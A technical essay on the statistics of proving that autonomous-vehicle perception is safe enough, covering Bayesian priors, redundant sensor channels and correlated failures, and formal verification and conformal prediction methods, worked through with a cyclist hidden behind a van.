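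None of the three models detects objects, but the result suggests a risk in the cyclist example. A detector might recognise real cyclists by their wheels and simulated ones by an unnaturally sharp outline. It would find both in full view, so the simulator would seem accurate. But if a parked car hid the wheels, the detector might miss the real cyclist and still find the simulated one by the sharp outline of its upper body.

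A small gap between simulation and reality can make an estimate of a very low error rate far too low. Suppose testers estimate one miss in a million encounters, with a 10% margin of error, but the simulator does not reproduce a kind of lens glare that causes a miss in one real encounter in 10,000. The true rate is then about 100 times the estimate. To show that such effects cause fewer than one miss in a million, the testers would have to compare simulation with reality over about three million real encounters and see no case in which the detector found the simulated cyclist but missed the real one. Those encounters would provide most of the data needed for an ordinary test.

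Perception error models, such as those of Piazzoni and colleagues, add random errors to the true list of objects, so they need no simulated images. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) cites work that used such models to estimate how often automatic emergency braking fails. According to that work, photorealistic images may be unnecessary if the model has the right distribution of errors. This is a sensible way to work out which misses cause crashes, but it cannot measure the miss rate, because engineers have to supply that rate themselves.

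### Giving credit for earlier evidence

Engineers usually know something about a car before they road-test it, and Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it with the test results. But a test without failures provides little information, so the updated estimate depends heavily on the prior. Engineers who choose a prior for mathematical convenience may add optimistic assumptions without realising it.

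*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem with conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only one partial belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles". That rate is a hundredth of the human rate in RAND's study. Many priors are consistent with this belief, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion.

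If the car has driven n miles without a death, the worst prior contains only two possibilities. With probability θ, the car only just meets the engineers' goal ε, and otherwise it is only just worse than the limit p that they want to demonstrate. A car that far exceeded the limit would probably have killed someone during the test, so the clean record would be stronger evidence against it. The confidence that the car meets the limit is then approximately

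θe^(−εn) ÷ (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

To show that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. With θ = 0.9 and n = 69 million, the first term is 0.893 and the second is 0.047, so the confidence is 0.893 ÷ 0.940, or 95%. RAND's method needs 275 million miles. Zhao and colleagues give the figures for prior confidence of 10% and 90%, and the other two rows follow from the same formula:

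| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The last row shows how strongly the result depends on the prior, since engineers who begin with 95% confidence in the stronger claim already have 95% confidence in the weaker one. The method also cannot support a claim that the rate is lower than the original goal, however far the car drives, because the engineers have expressed no belief about lower rates.

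A single death changes the result greatly. The worst prior then puts the 90% belief on a car that would almost never kill anyone, so one death is very strong evidence against that belief. If the lowest conceivable rate is one death in 10¹⁵ miles, as Zhao and colleagues assume, the car must drive about 1.6 billion miles to show that it is as safe as human drivers, compared with 435 million under the ordinary test that allows one death.

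Zhao and colleagues also consider a software update or a move to another city. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more, and if they are 80% confident, about 170 million more.

### Expanding the fleet in steps

A company that cannot yet show a low death rate may be able to justify a smaller claim, such as a 95% chance of no mishap in the next year. Bishop and colleagues use such claims to plan a gradual expansion, which they call bootstrapping confidence. Their basic version starts with the probability that the car's design has no fault that could ever cause a mishap. If that probability is 92% and the fleet has driven a million miles without a mishap, the engineers can be 95% confident of driving another five million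 miles without one.

The factor of five comes from the worst kind of hidden fault. A fault that causes frequent mishaps would probably have caused one in the first million miles, and an extremely rare one would probably not cause any in the next five million. The most dangerous fault is between these, causing a mishap about once in 2.7 million miles. Even if the engineers allow for that fault, the chance of a mishap in the next five million miles is only about 5%.

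The fleet uses up its permitted miles faster as it grows. A fleet of constant size that has operated for a year without a mishap can operate for five more. If a factory has added cars at a steady rate from the beginning, the fleet can operate for only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, more years. In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles run for two years before a factory begins adding ten a month, which cuts the period of further operation to 10 months. If the factory instead adds three a month for the first year, the period never falls below 15.4 months. A company or regulator could use such figures to decide how fast a fleet should expand.

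Bishop and colleagues acknowledge several limits. After one mishap, none of the confidence remains. The calculation also requires that the vehicle and its surroundings not become more dangerous, but a routine software release introduced Waymo's school-bus fault. The starting assumption that the design has no dangerous faults may suit a slow vehicle in a fenced-off mine, but hardly a learned detector in city traffic. Engineers can assume a very low failure rate instead of zero, but the further the fleet drives, the lower the rate they need to show.

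### Where could the prior come from?

For conventional software, engineers can base a prior on the record of similar programs that went through similar checks. For a learned model, they would need to know something like "nine in ten detectors developed this way met the goal", which requires someone to have measured the earlier detectors. Showing that even one car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles would take about 27 billion miles without a death, 100 times Waymo's driverless total.

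Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation as another source, but a prior based on simulated driving is only as good as the simulated images. They put more hope in a separate safety system that doesn't use machine learning and is simple enough to verify by conventional methods, such as one that brakes when lidar detects a fixed obstacle. Bishop and colleagues doubt that this would be enough for consumer cars on public roads, where dangerous situations can be too complex for a simple check. To protect the cyclist behind the van, such a system would have to react to someone not yet in the car's path. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) wrote that justifying strong enough priors for self-driving cars was an unsolved problem.

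Moderate targets are more realistic. Suppose engineers want to show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one cyclist in 10,000, the lenient target from earlier. If they are already 90% confident that it misses no more than one in 100,000, the formula requires about 8,300 encounters without a miss instead of 30,000. They could base that prior confidence on earlier detectors from the same development process, each tested on 300,000 recorded encounters. For the strict target of one in 9 million, they would need to be 90% confident that the detector misses no more than one in 90 million, and testing a single earlier detector to that level would take 270 million encounters.

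## Do several sensors or models make the target reachable?

Instead of showing a very low miss rate for one detector, engineers can give the car two separate perception channels, such as one that uses only cameras and one that uses only lidar and radar. The car brakes if either channel reports a cyclist. Suppose each channel misses one cyclist in 10,000. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one channel makes a miss by the other no more likely, the chance that both miss the same cyclist is

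1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

Testing each channel to its own level takes 30,000 encounters without a miss, while testing the pair directly would take 300 million. To meet the strict target of one miss in 9 million, each channel would only have to miss fewer than one cyclist in 3,000, which takes 9,000 encounters without a miss to show.

A car that brakes when either channel reports something will also brake for the false alarms of both. Many designs therefore use three channels and brake if at least two agree. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety work behind a BMW system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one of their simplified examples, a camera, a lidar and a radar miss 0, 1 and 2 of the same 1,000 pedestrians. The researchers estimate each miss rate as (misses + 1)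 ÷ 1,002, to allow for the small sample. If the misses are independent, two or more sensors fail together with a probability of about

(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) ÷ 1,002² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the whole system to reach the same estimate would take about 100,000 successful stops, so assuming independence reduces the testing needed by a factor of 100.

### Mobileye's case for separate channels

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has built much of its safety case on this argument. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, sets a target of at most one accident caused by the car's own errors per billion hours. Checking the perception system directly would take more than a billion hours of driving. The paper proposes three subsystems, each built independently on a different technology,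 that decide by majority vote whether a situation is dangerous.

The proposal does not require complete independence. It assumes that for any two subsystems

P(both miss) ≤ c × P(first misses) × P(second misses)

Here, c is the limit on how many times more common joint misses may be than chance would produce, so c = 1 means they are no more common than chance. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, the vote misses it with probability at most 3cp². False alarms have the same limit, so the total error probability is at most 6cp². The paper estimates that reaching 10⁻⁹ takes on the order of 10⁵ examples per subsystem instead of 10⁹.

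That estimate is based on a small value of c. If c is 100, each subsystem has to be ten times better and needs ten times as many examples. In the worst case, the subsystems always fail together, so c equals 1/p and the benefit disappears. The paper gives physical reasons to expect c to be low but does not measure it. Radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths. Fog and heavy rain affect both cameras and lidar, but according to the paper, a camera is likely to miss objects in such weather and a lidar to report false ones, so they would seldom make the same mistake.

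Mobileye later reduced the three subsystems to two complete channels. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two fleets of test cars, one with only cameras and one with only radar and lidar. Mobileye states that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' miss probabilities, so validation would take tens of thousands of hours instead of hundreds of millions.

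A vote works for a yes-or-no question such as whether to brake, but Mobileye points out that it gives no answer if three systems propose turning left, turning right and going straight. For such cases, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz's *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* proposes that a "primary" system make a prediction, such as where the lane runs, and a "guardian" check it. If the guardian rejects the prediction, the car uses one from a third system, the "fallback". The result can be wrong only if at least two of the three systems fail, so if each fails independently with probability ε, the combined error rate is again on the order of ε².

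The same presentation argues against feeding all the sensors into one large network. In its simplified mathematical model, a network trained this way stays at the error rate of a single sensor for a long time, because it learns from the easier sensors and neglects the hard one. Systems trained separately and combined by a vote reach the lower rate easily. This is a good reason to train the systems separately, but the model assumes, rather than shows, that the sensors' errors are unrelated.

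### Butler and Finelli's reply

Butler and Finelli had examined the same idea for conventional software, where separate teams write versions of a program from one specification and a voter compares the programs' outputs. Engineers can reasonably expect electronic components in separate boxes, with separate power supplies, to break down independently. But programming errors come from human reasoning, and two teams may make the same mistake.

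Let E₁, E₂ and E₃ stand for failures of three versions on the same input. The vote fails with probability

P(system) = P(E₁ and E₂) + P(E₁ and E₃) + P(E₂ and E₃) − 2P(E₁ and E₂ and E₃)

The last term corrects for counting triple failures three times. If the versions fail independently, each with probability p, the total is about 3p². With p = 10⁻⁶ and one run per second, the probability that the system fails within an hour is 3 × 10⁻¹² × 3,600, or about 10⁻⁸. That counts as ultra-reliable, although each version needs only about 3 million test runs, which take 35 days at one run per second.

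Without assuming that versions fail independently, Butler and Finelli put the probability of system failure anywhere between 0 and about 10⁻² (1%). Their upper limit counts every failure of any version as a system failure. Under majority voting, each system failure requires at least two version failures, which halves the upper limit to about 0.5%. That is still 500,000 times the figure for independent versions.

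Tests of the separate versions cannot narrow this range, because the formula contains the joint probabilities themselves. The system fails whenever any two versions fail together, so

P(Eᵢ and Eⱼ) ≤ P(system)

For the system to fail less than once in a billion hours, every pair of sensors or models must fail together less often than that. Measuring how often they fail together directly takes the impractically long test that redundancy was meant to avoid.

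A shorter test can give false reassurance. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. Engineers who test the system for 100 years will see no joint failure about 92% of the time. If they conclude that the versions fail independently, they will claim a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

In the best-known experiment on this question, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs (as reported by Butler and Finelli). The average version failed on 0.07% of the inputs, so two average versions would both fail on about one input in 2 million if their failures were independent. Joint failures were much more common than expected under independence, which Knight and Leveson rejected at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers' experiments led to the same conclusion, although there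 has been some debate about the credibility of such work.

These programs were fairly unreliable, so the result may not carry over to very reliable ones. Butler and Finelli acknowledge this, but they note that defenders of redundancy face the same limitation. Although an experiment of practical length can show that an assumption of independence is wrong, it cannot confirm the assumption for ultra-reliable software.

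### Why detectors fail on the same cyclists

A camera and a lidar differ more than two programs written from the same specification, so their errors may be less closely related. But two channels can fail together without sharing any component, simply because some cyclists are harder to detect than others. In the following invented example, each channel misses one cyclist in 10,000 overall. The rows differ in how concentrated those misses are, and within the difficult encounters the two channels err independently:

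| Where all the misses occur | Each channel's miss rate there | Both channels miss |
|---|---|---|
| In encounters of every kind | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| In the hardest 1% of encounters | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| In the hardest 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| In the hardest 0.01% | every cyclist | 1 in 10,000 |

Testing each channel separately would give the same results in all four rows. In the second row, where c is 100, the pair's error rate is nine times the strict target of one in 9 million.

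Occlusion alone can noticeably correlate two networks' errors. Suppose both networks miss 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of largely occluded ones, as YOLOv8x did on KITTI. Suppose also that one pedestrian in ten is largely occluded, the rest are fully visible, and the networks' errors are otherwise unrelated. Each network then misses 5.4% of pedestrians. Both miss the same pedestrian 0.81% of the time, compared with 0.29% if their errors were independent. When one network misses a pedestrian, the other also does 15% of the time.

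Those miss rates are for single images and are much higher than would be acceptable over a whole encounter, so the 15% does not apply directly to rare misses. It also leaves out everything else that two networks may share, such as darkness, training images and the annotators' omissions. Werling and colleagues describe training the radar, lidar and camera channels on independent datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely. This helps if a fault comes from a quirk of one dataset, but it helps less if engineers collected all the datasets on roads where cargo bikes are rare.

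*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines a vote among several learned models with a fallback path that uses no AI. Such a path does not share the models' training faults, but it may still have the same view of the road.

### The van hides the cyclist from every sensor on the car

Cameras and lidar both need a clear line of sight, so a van that hides a cyclist from one also hides her from the other. This is a common-cause failure, in which one condition makes several supposedly separate components fail together. Mobileye's argument about fog does not apply here, because the sensors receive no signal from the cyclist that they could misinterpret in different ways.

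Mounting the sensors in different places on the car barely extends their view behind the van. Suppose the corner of the van is 20 metres ahead and the cyclist is riding 1 metre beyond it. Moving a sensor 1 metre sideways, away from the van, lets it see only another 5 centimetres behind the corner. At 10 km/h, the cyclist covers that distance in 0.02 seconds, which is less than one frame.

Radar cannot penetrate the van's metal body either, but part of its signal may pass under the van and reflect off the road, which occasionally reveals a hidden object. If the radar detected the cyclist this way, a two-out-of-three vote would reject the detection because the camera and lidar would still detect nothing. A system that brakes on a radar detection alone would brake for the cyclist, but it would also brake for every metal object that triggers a false detection.

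A roadside camera across the street has a much better view. If it can see the cyclist 8 metres before she reaches the car's path, the car has 2.9 seconds' warning instead of the 0.7 seconds it has once she passes the van's edge. The roadside camera removes the van as a common cause of failure, but it helps only where one is installed and while the radio link works. The car also needs a regular signal that the camera is running, or it could treat a broken link as an empty road. If the roadside detector uses the same neural network as the car, it may miss the same unusual bicycles.

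Where no second viewpoint exists, the car can only compensate by driving more cautiously. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* requires a car to assume that any hidden spot may contain a road user moving at any speed, unless that assumption would be unreasonable. Mobileye says that on a residential street lined with parked vehicles, a car that allowed for a child on a very fast electric bike would have to crawl and would block traffic. Society therefore accepts some risk. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, ask companies to be transparent about where they draw the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. The rate of collisions with hidden cyclists then depends largely on where that line is drawn, and adding another sensor to the car will hardly change the rate.

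### How much testing a small correlation costs

Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, calculated how dependence between sensors affects how much testing is needed. They considered three identical sensors with a majority vote and a target of one safety-relevant error in 10 million hours. They described the dependence by ρ, the correlation between the sensors' errors. When errors are rare, ρ is almost exactly the chance that a second sensor errs when the first does.

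The table shows how long each sensor has to run without an error to give 95% confidence that the system meets the target. Berk and colleagues report the figures for 0, 0.0001 and 1, and the other two follow from their formulas:

| Correlation ρ | Chance that a second sensor shares an error | Error-free testing per sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 in 1.5 million | 40 hours |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 | 5,900 hours |
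| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | about 570,000 hours |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 | about 5 million hours |
| 1 | certain | 19.2 million hours |

The 40-hour figure is low partly because the calculation treats each twentieth of a second separately. Two independent errors seldom fall within the same twentieth of a second, but real errors can last much longer. If each lasted ten seconds, the same formula would give about 550 hours, even with no correlation.

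A correlation between sensors that is too small to notice in ordinary testing can still cause most of the combined system's failures. If each sensor errs once in 10 million hours, a correlation of 0.00001 makes the system fail about 7 million times as often as one would predict by assuming independence. Even then, the system would fail only about three times in a trillion hours.

Berk and colleagues chose correlation values for a synthetic case rather than measuring them on real sensors, and they warn that showing a low correlation would probably take additional testing. Their figures let us estimate how much. At a correlation of 0.0001, each sensor is allowed about one error per 3,000 hours, so the three together make about one error per 1,000 hours. To meet the target, no more than one in 10,000 of those errors can involve two sensors. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 errors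 with none shared between sensors, or 30 million hours of driving, which would be enough to test the whole system directly.

The majority vote is also a simplification. Berk and colleagues doubt it will be widely used and expect modern methods of combining sensor data to perform better. A real system could therefore be safer than the table implies, but engineers would still need to know how often its sensors fail together.

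### Lowering the risk and claiming a lower number

A second channel can make a car much safer without making its safety much easier to demonstrate. In the example where all the misses occur in the hardest 1% of encounters, adding a second channel cuts the miss rate from one in 10,000 to one in a million.

Separate tests of the two channels, however, let engineers claim only one miss in 10,000 for the pair. The two channels cannot both miss a cyclist more often than either one does alone, but the tests do not rule out that they always miss the same cyclists. For a two-out-of-three vote, the guaranteed limit is slightly worse, at 1.5 misses in 10,000. The vote fails when at least two channels miss the same cyclist, so the three channels' combined three misses in 10,000 could cause at most 1.5 failures.

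Engineers can support a stronger claim by modeling the common causes. For example, rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and also makes the road slippery. Werling and colleagues model rain as a shared influence on both, because treating the two effects as independent would understate the risk. Engineers can do the same for channels that both perform badly in low sun or on objects behind parked cars. They would measure each channel's miss rate in that condition and multiply the rates only within it. If they had identified the hardest 1% of encounters in the earlier example, this method would give the correct answer of one in a million. The calculation would still omit any shared cause that nobody had listed.

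The other way is to run both channels on the same car and count joint misses. Separate fleets like Mobileye's cannot do this on their own, because the two sets of cars do not meet the same cyclists. People can find single misses by reviewing only the encounters where the two channels disagree. The channels do not disagree when both miss the same cyclist, so finding joint misses takes another source, such as careful labelling or a roadside camera.

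With two channels that each miss one cyclist in 10,000, the pair meets the strict target only if c is at most about 11. Showing that c is this low takes about 27 million encounters without a joint miss, as many as it would take to show that a single detector meets the strict target.

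## Can a low error rate be proved instead of sampled?

A proof that a detector finds every cyclist would remove the need for 27 million encounters without a miss, because it would cover inputs that nobody has tested. So far, researchers have proved such claims only for much simpler sets of inputs. Other methods give weaker guarantees, which hold with a stated probability or only at certain points.

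### Carrying ranges through a network

Formal verification calculates limits on a network's output over a mathematically defined set of inputs. Its simplest form is interval bound propagation. Suppose a toy network scores the presence of a cyclist from two pixels, with brightness x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4. It has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂

The score for these pixels is 0.6. To find out how far it could fall if each pixel became up to 0.1 brighter or darker, the engineers replace every number with a range:

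- x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
- h₁ lies between 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2.
- h₂ lies between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
- The score lies between 0.4 and 0.8.

If the detection threshold is 0.3, this proves that no such change can cause a miss. If the threshold is 0.45, the method cannot prove this, although the detector is still safe. Since x₁ is never smaller than x₂ here, the score simplifies to x₁, which never falls below 0.5. The calculated range is too wide because its lower end uses 0.3 for x₂ in one neuron and 0.5 in the other. In a network with many layers, this excess width builds up.

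Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, ran into this problem with a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used 40 synthetic images of Reykjavík's airport in clear weather, and counted a box as certified if its overlap with the true box provably stayed at 50% or more. Plain interval propagation certified no boxes at all. CROWN, a method that keeps track of how neurons depend on the same pixels, did much better once the researchers also calculated the worst possible overlap exactly:

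| Change to the image | Size of change and share of boxes certified |
|---|---|
| Noise (each pixel changes separately) | 0.0004: 97%; 0.0006: 75%; 0.0008: 28% |
| Brightness (all pixels shift together) | 0.004: 94%; 0.006: 86%; 0.008: 67% |
| Contrast (all pixels scale together) | 0.01: 83%; 0.02: 59%; 0.03: 38% |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, noise of 0.0008 is about a fifth of the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image. The network outputs only one box's coordinates, with no confidence score, so it always reports a runway. The proof covers only where the box goes, not whether the network misses anything. A full landing system would need a second network to find the runway's corners. Cohen and colleagues combined their results with another team's and estimate that the two stages together could be fully certified only for noise up to 0.00000001.

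A benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) comes closer to addressing missed objects. Verification tools must prove that, under any small change to the image, at least one box still reports the same object with confidence above the threshold. The detector is a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller core network, and it takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. If an image 1,920 pixels wide were scaled down to that width, a cyclist 100 pixels wide would shrink to about three pixels.

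*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) puts the practical limit of exact verification at a few thousand neurons. CROWN could handle the runway network, which has about 900,000 neurons, because its bounds don't have to be exact, though this means they may be too loose to prove a true statement.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works on full-size detectors and does not need access to their internals, but it gives up certainty. *Detection as Regression* (2020) applies it to bounding boxes. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the detector on all of them and reports the median of each box coordinate. A small change to the original image can move that median only so far. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the change has a total size of at most ε, the new median lies between two percentiles of the old results:

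lower percentile = Φ(−ε ÷ σ) and upper percentile = Φ(ε ÷ σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε equals σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. Suppose the left edge of a cyclist's box has a median position of pixel 400, with 392 at the 16th percentile and 409 at the 84th. No change of size ε can then move the reported edge outside the range 392 to 409. The software does the same for the other edges and calculates the smallest possible overlap with the true box. Because it estimates the percentiles from a limited number of copies, the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

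The guarantee applies to the smoothed detector, so the car has to run that version on the road. With 2,000 copies per frame and 20 frames a second, the car has to run the detector 40,000 times a second.

The guarantee also covers only small changes, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If σ and ε are both 0.25, it does not cover turning one pixel of a grey-scale image from black to white, which is a change of size 1. A hedge in front of a cyclist's wheels changes thousands of pixels. *COMMIT* (2024) extends smoothing to systems that combine several sensors, and to physical changes such as rotating an object. It divides the range of the change into small intervals and takes the worst overlap in any of them. Physical changes are closer to what happens on a road, but engineers still have to specify each kind in advance.

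### Choosing a miss rate with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled calibration data to decide how cautious a detector should be. Suppose engineers have 99 images of cyclists and measure how much each detected box would have to grow to contain the whole cyclist. They sort the 99 values from smallest to largest and enlarge every future box by the 95th value. If a new cyclist is drawn from the same source, her value is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the other 99, so the enlarged box contains her at least 95% of the time.

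That guarantee covers only cyclists the detector has found. To limit misses, engineers can calibrate the confidence threshold instead. With one cyclist per encounter, the rule that *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* uses is to choose the highest threshold for which

(misses in the calibration data + 1) ÷ (number of calibration encounters + 1) ≤ target miss rate

For a target of 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, the inequality holds only with at least 999,999 encounters and no misses. With one miss, the engineers need at least 1,999,999 encounters. Lowering the threshold cannot remove a miss if the detector proposes no box for that cyclist.

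The zero-failure formula requires 3 million encounters to meet the same one-in-a-million target at 95% confidence. Conformal prediction needs a third as many because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the average miss rate over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, so the threshold from the set they did collect may be too lenient. After 999,999 encounters without a miss, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is still three in a million.

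Published targets for detectors are far looser. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* allows YOLOv8x to miss 20% of objects. On photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand, using a separate threshold for each condition kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. With a single threshold for all conditions, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. On another dataset, with a threshold calibrated on clear days, it missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Lowering that rate to 20% resulted in 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which would make a car that brakes for every detection undrivable.

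The guarantee also depends on the labels and does not cover false alarms. In the experiments in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, a detector identified the moon as a kite, and this did not count as an error. In another image, the guarantee failed because an annotator had labelled a statue as a person.

Engineers can at least use a better statistical unit than the single frame. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calibrates a camera-based monitor on whole trajectories so that, with a chosen probability, it recognises a given condition at every moment of a new trajectory. For cyclists, this approach would count each encounter as one trial instead of treating its frames as independent evidence.

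### A certificate based on random disturbances

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances, and that developers show by sampling that their model meets the limit. For an emergency braking system, the disturbances might be glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, each weighted by how often it occurs. The method does not require access to the model's internals, so a regulator could test a model that its supplier keeps secret.

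For each image, the software generates many randomly disturbed copies and records the highest confidence the model gives to any wrong answer on each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution, sometimes after a transformation, the software uses that distribution to calculate the chance of a failure. Suppose the scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score above 0.50 counts as a failure. This threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and a normally distributed score exceeds it about once in a billion times.

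That one-in-a-billion event has not occurred in any test. The figure comes from the assumed shape of the curve, as with extrapolation from near misses. If the scores instead follow a Student's t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom and the same average and spread, the chance is about one in 38,000. A normality test on a hundred samples would often fail to distinguish the two distributions. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold if the scores are not normal, and that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

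To cover a whole category, such as "pedestrian detected", the software repeats this for many images and averages the results. But it uses only images that the model classifies correctly before any disturbance, so the average excludes any pedestrian the detector misses in the original image.

The proposed limit for emergency braking is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. The final check compares this with a failure probability per disturbed image, although a camera may record 72,000 images an hour. It also relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average can stray from the true average. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, the number of samples is

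n = ln(1 ÷ 0.01) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At a billion samples a second, that would take 73 years. The zero-failure formula needs only 4.6 billion samples for the same limit and confidence.

Levy and Perl cite a comparison with exact calculations on networks of 300 neurons, in which the sampled failure probabilities were off by less than 1%. This is good evidence that the method can measure moderate failure rates, but an error of one percentage point would be ten million times the proposed limit.

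### Checking every input

When there are few enough possible inputs, engineers can check them all. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this for two simplified systems that advise pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. The correct advice is already known for every point on a grid of situations, but storing it in a table would take at least 4 GiB of memory, several times what current flight computers have. The researchers trained small networks to reproduce the table, compared them with it at every grid point, and stored every point where a network was wrong in a correction table, called a safety net. In flight, the software looks in the correction table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

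The networks matched the original table at 99.65% of grid points in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one. With their correction tables, the two systems need about 5 and 223 MiB respectively. They then match the original table at every grid point, however bad the networks are, because extra errors only make the correction table longer. For a situation between grid points, the software uses the advice for the nearest point, and the guarantee does not cover whether that advice is right for the actual situation.

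This works because each network has only three or four numbers as input, such as the other aircraft's distance, bearing and heading. An image has far more:

| Input | Numbers in the input | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One horizontal collision network | 3 | 53,792 |
| One vertical collision network | 4 | 4,053,465 |
| A 10 by 10 image with only black and white pixels | 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| A 52 by 52 colour image | 8,112 | a number with 19,536 digits |

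Checking every 10 by 10 image made of black and white pixels, at a billion images a second, would take 40 trillion years. Engineers would also need the right answer for each image, and no table of those answers exists. Rounding an input to the nearest stored one is less suitable for images too. Two situations with nearly the same distance and bearing usually call for the same advice, but the stored picture nearest to a new street scene may show a different street.

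A safety net could still check a car's braking rule, which might depend only on a cyclist's distance, speed and direction. But while the other aircraft in the collision avoidance system broadcasts its position by radio, a cyclist does not, so the braking rule works only if the detector finds her.

### No formula for a cyclist behind a van

A proof can cover "every image within 0.0008 of this one", but nobody can define the set of all images that show a cyclist behind a van. The definition would have to include every such image, whatever the bicycle, coat, van or shadow looks like, and exclude all others. A program that could decide whether an image belongs to the set would already be a perfect detector for such cyclists.

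Proofs about many individual photographs do not prove an error rate for all the images a detector will receive. In a twentieth of a second, a cyclist riding at 10 km/h moves 14 centimetres, which changes the image far more than the noise certified in the runway study. If engineers prove that a detector's answers hold under small changes to 10,000 photographs from separate encounters, they still have a sample of 10,000 encounters, and the usual upper confidence bound on the error rate is one in 3,300. A proof can also cover a wrong answer, since a detector that misses a cyclist can provably keep missing her under every small change.

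Some researchers have tried to model the camera mathematically, so that a proof can start from the scene instead of the image. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) mention such models for aircraft landing cameras and racing-car lidars, but consider them too limited to generalise to real-world systems.

### Specifying only what the controller needs

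Perception contracts set a limit on the perception system's error without describing images. According to Peper and colleagues, this limit is just strict enough to prove that the whole vehicle behaves safely.

For example, suppose a car travels at 14 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and needs 20 metres to stop. Under the contract, the reported distance is never off by more than 2 metres. The controller brakes as soon as the reported distance is 23 metres or less. In the last frame before braking, the reported distance was more than 23 metres, so the true distance was more than 21. The car travels 0.7 metres between frames, so it starts braking more than 20.3 metres from the obstacle and stops in time, assuming the brakes act at once.

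The proof works for any obstacle, whatever it looks like, and it permits harmless errors. But someone still has to show that the detector keeps the contract. If it may break the contract in no more than one encounter in 9 million, showing this takes 27 million encounters without a violation. Meeting a contract may be easier than finding every cyclist in every frame, but the test is just as long. A contract also can't require the car to report a cyclist while the van hides her completely. The proof would have to start once enough of her is visible, and it would hold only if the car were going slowly enough by then.

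Peper and colleagues replace the fixed limit with measured probabilities. They divide the vehicle's possible states into small tiles, sample the perception system's estimates in each tile and calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each estimate. They then use software to calculate the vehicle's lowest chance of completing its task safely, given the worst probabilities within those intervals. Finally, they collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely the true probabilities there are to lie within the intervals. The result is a claim such as 95% confidence that the vehicle has at least a 69% chance of success.

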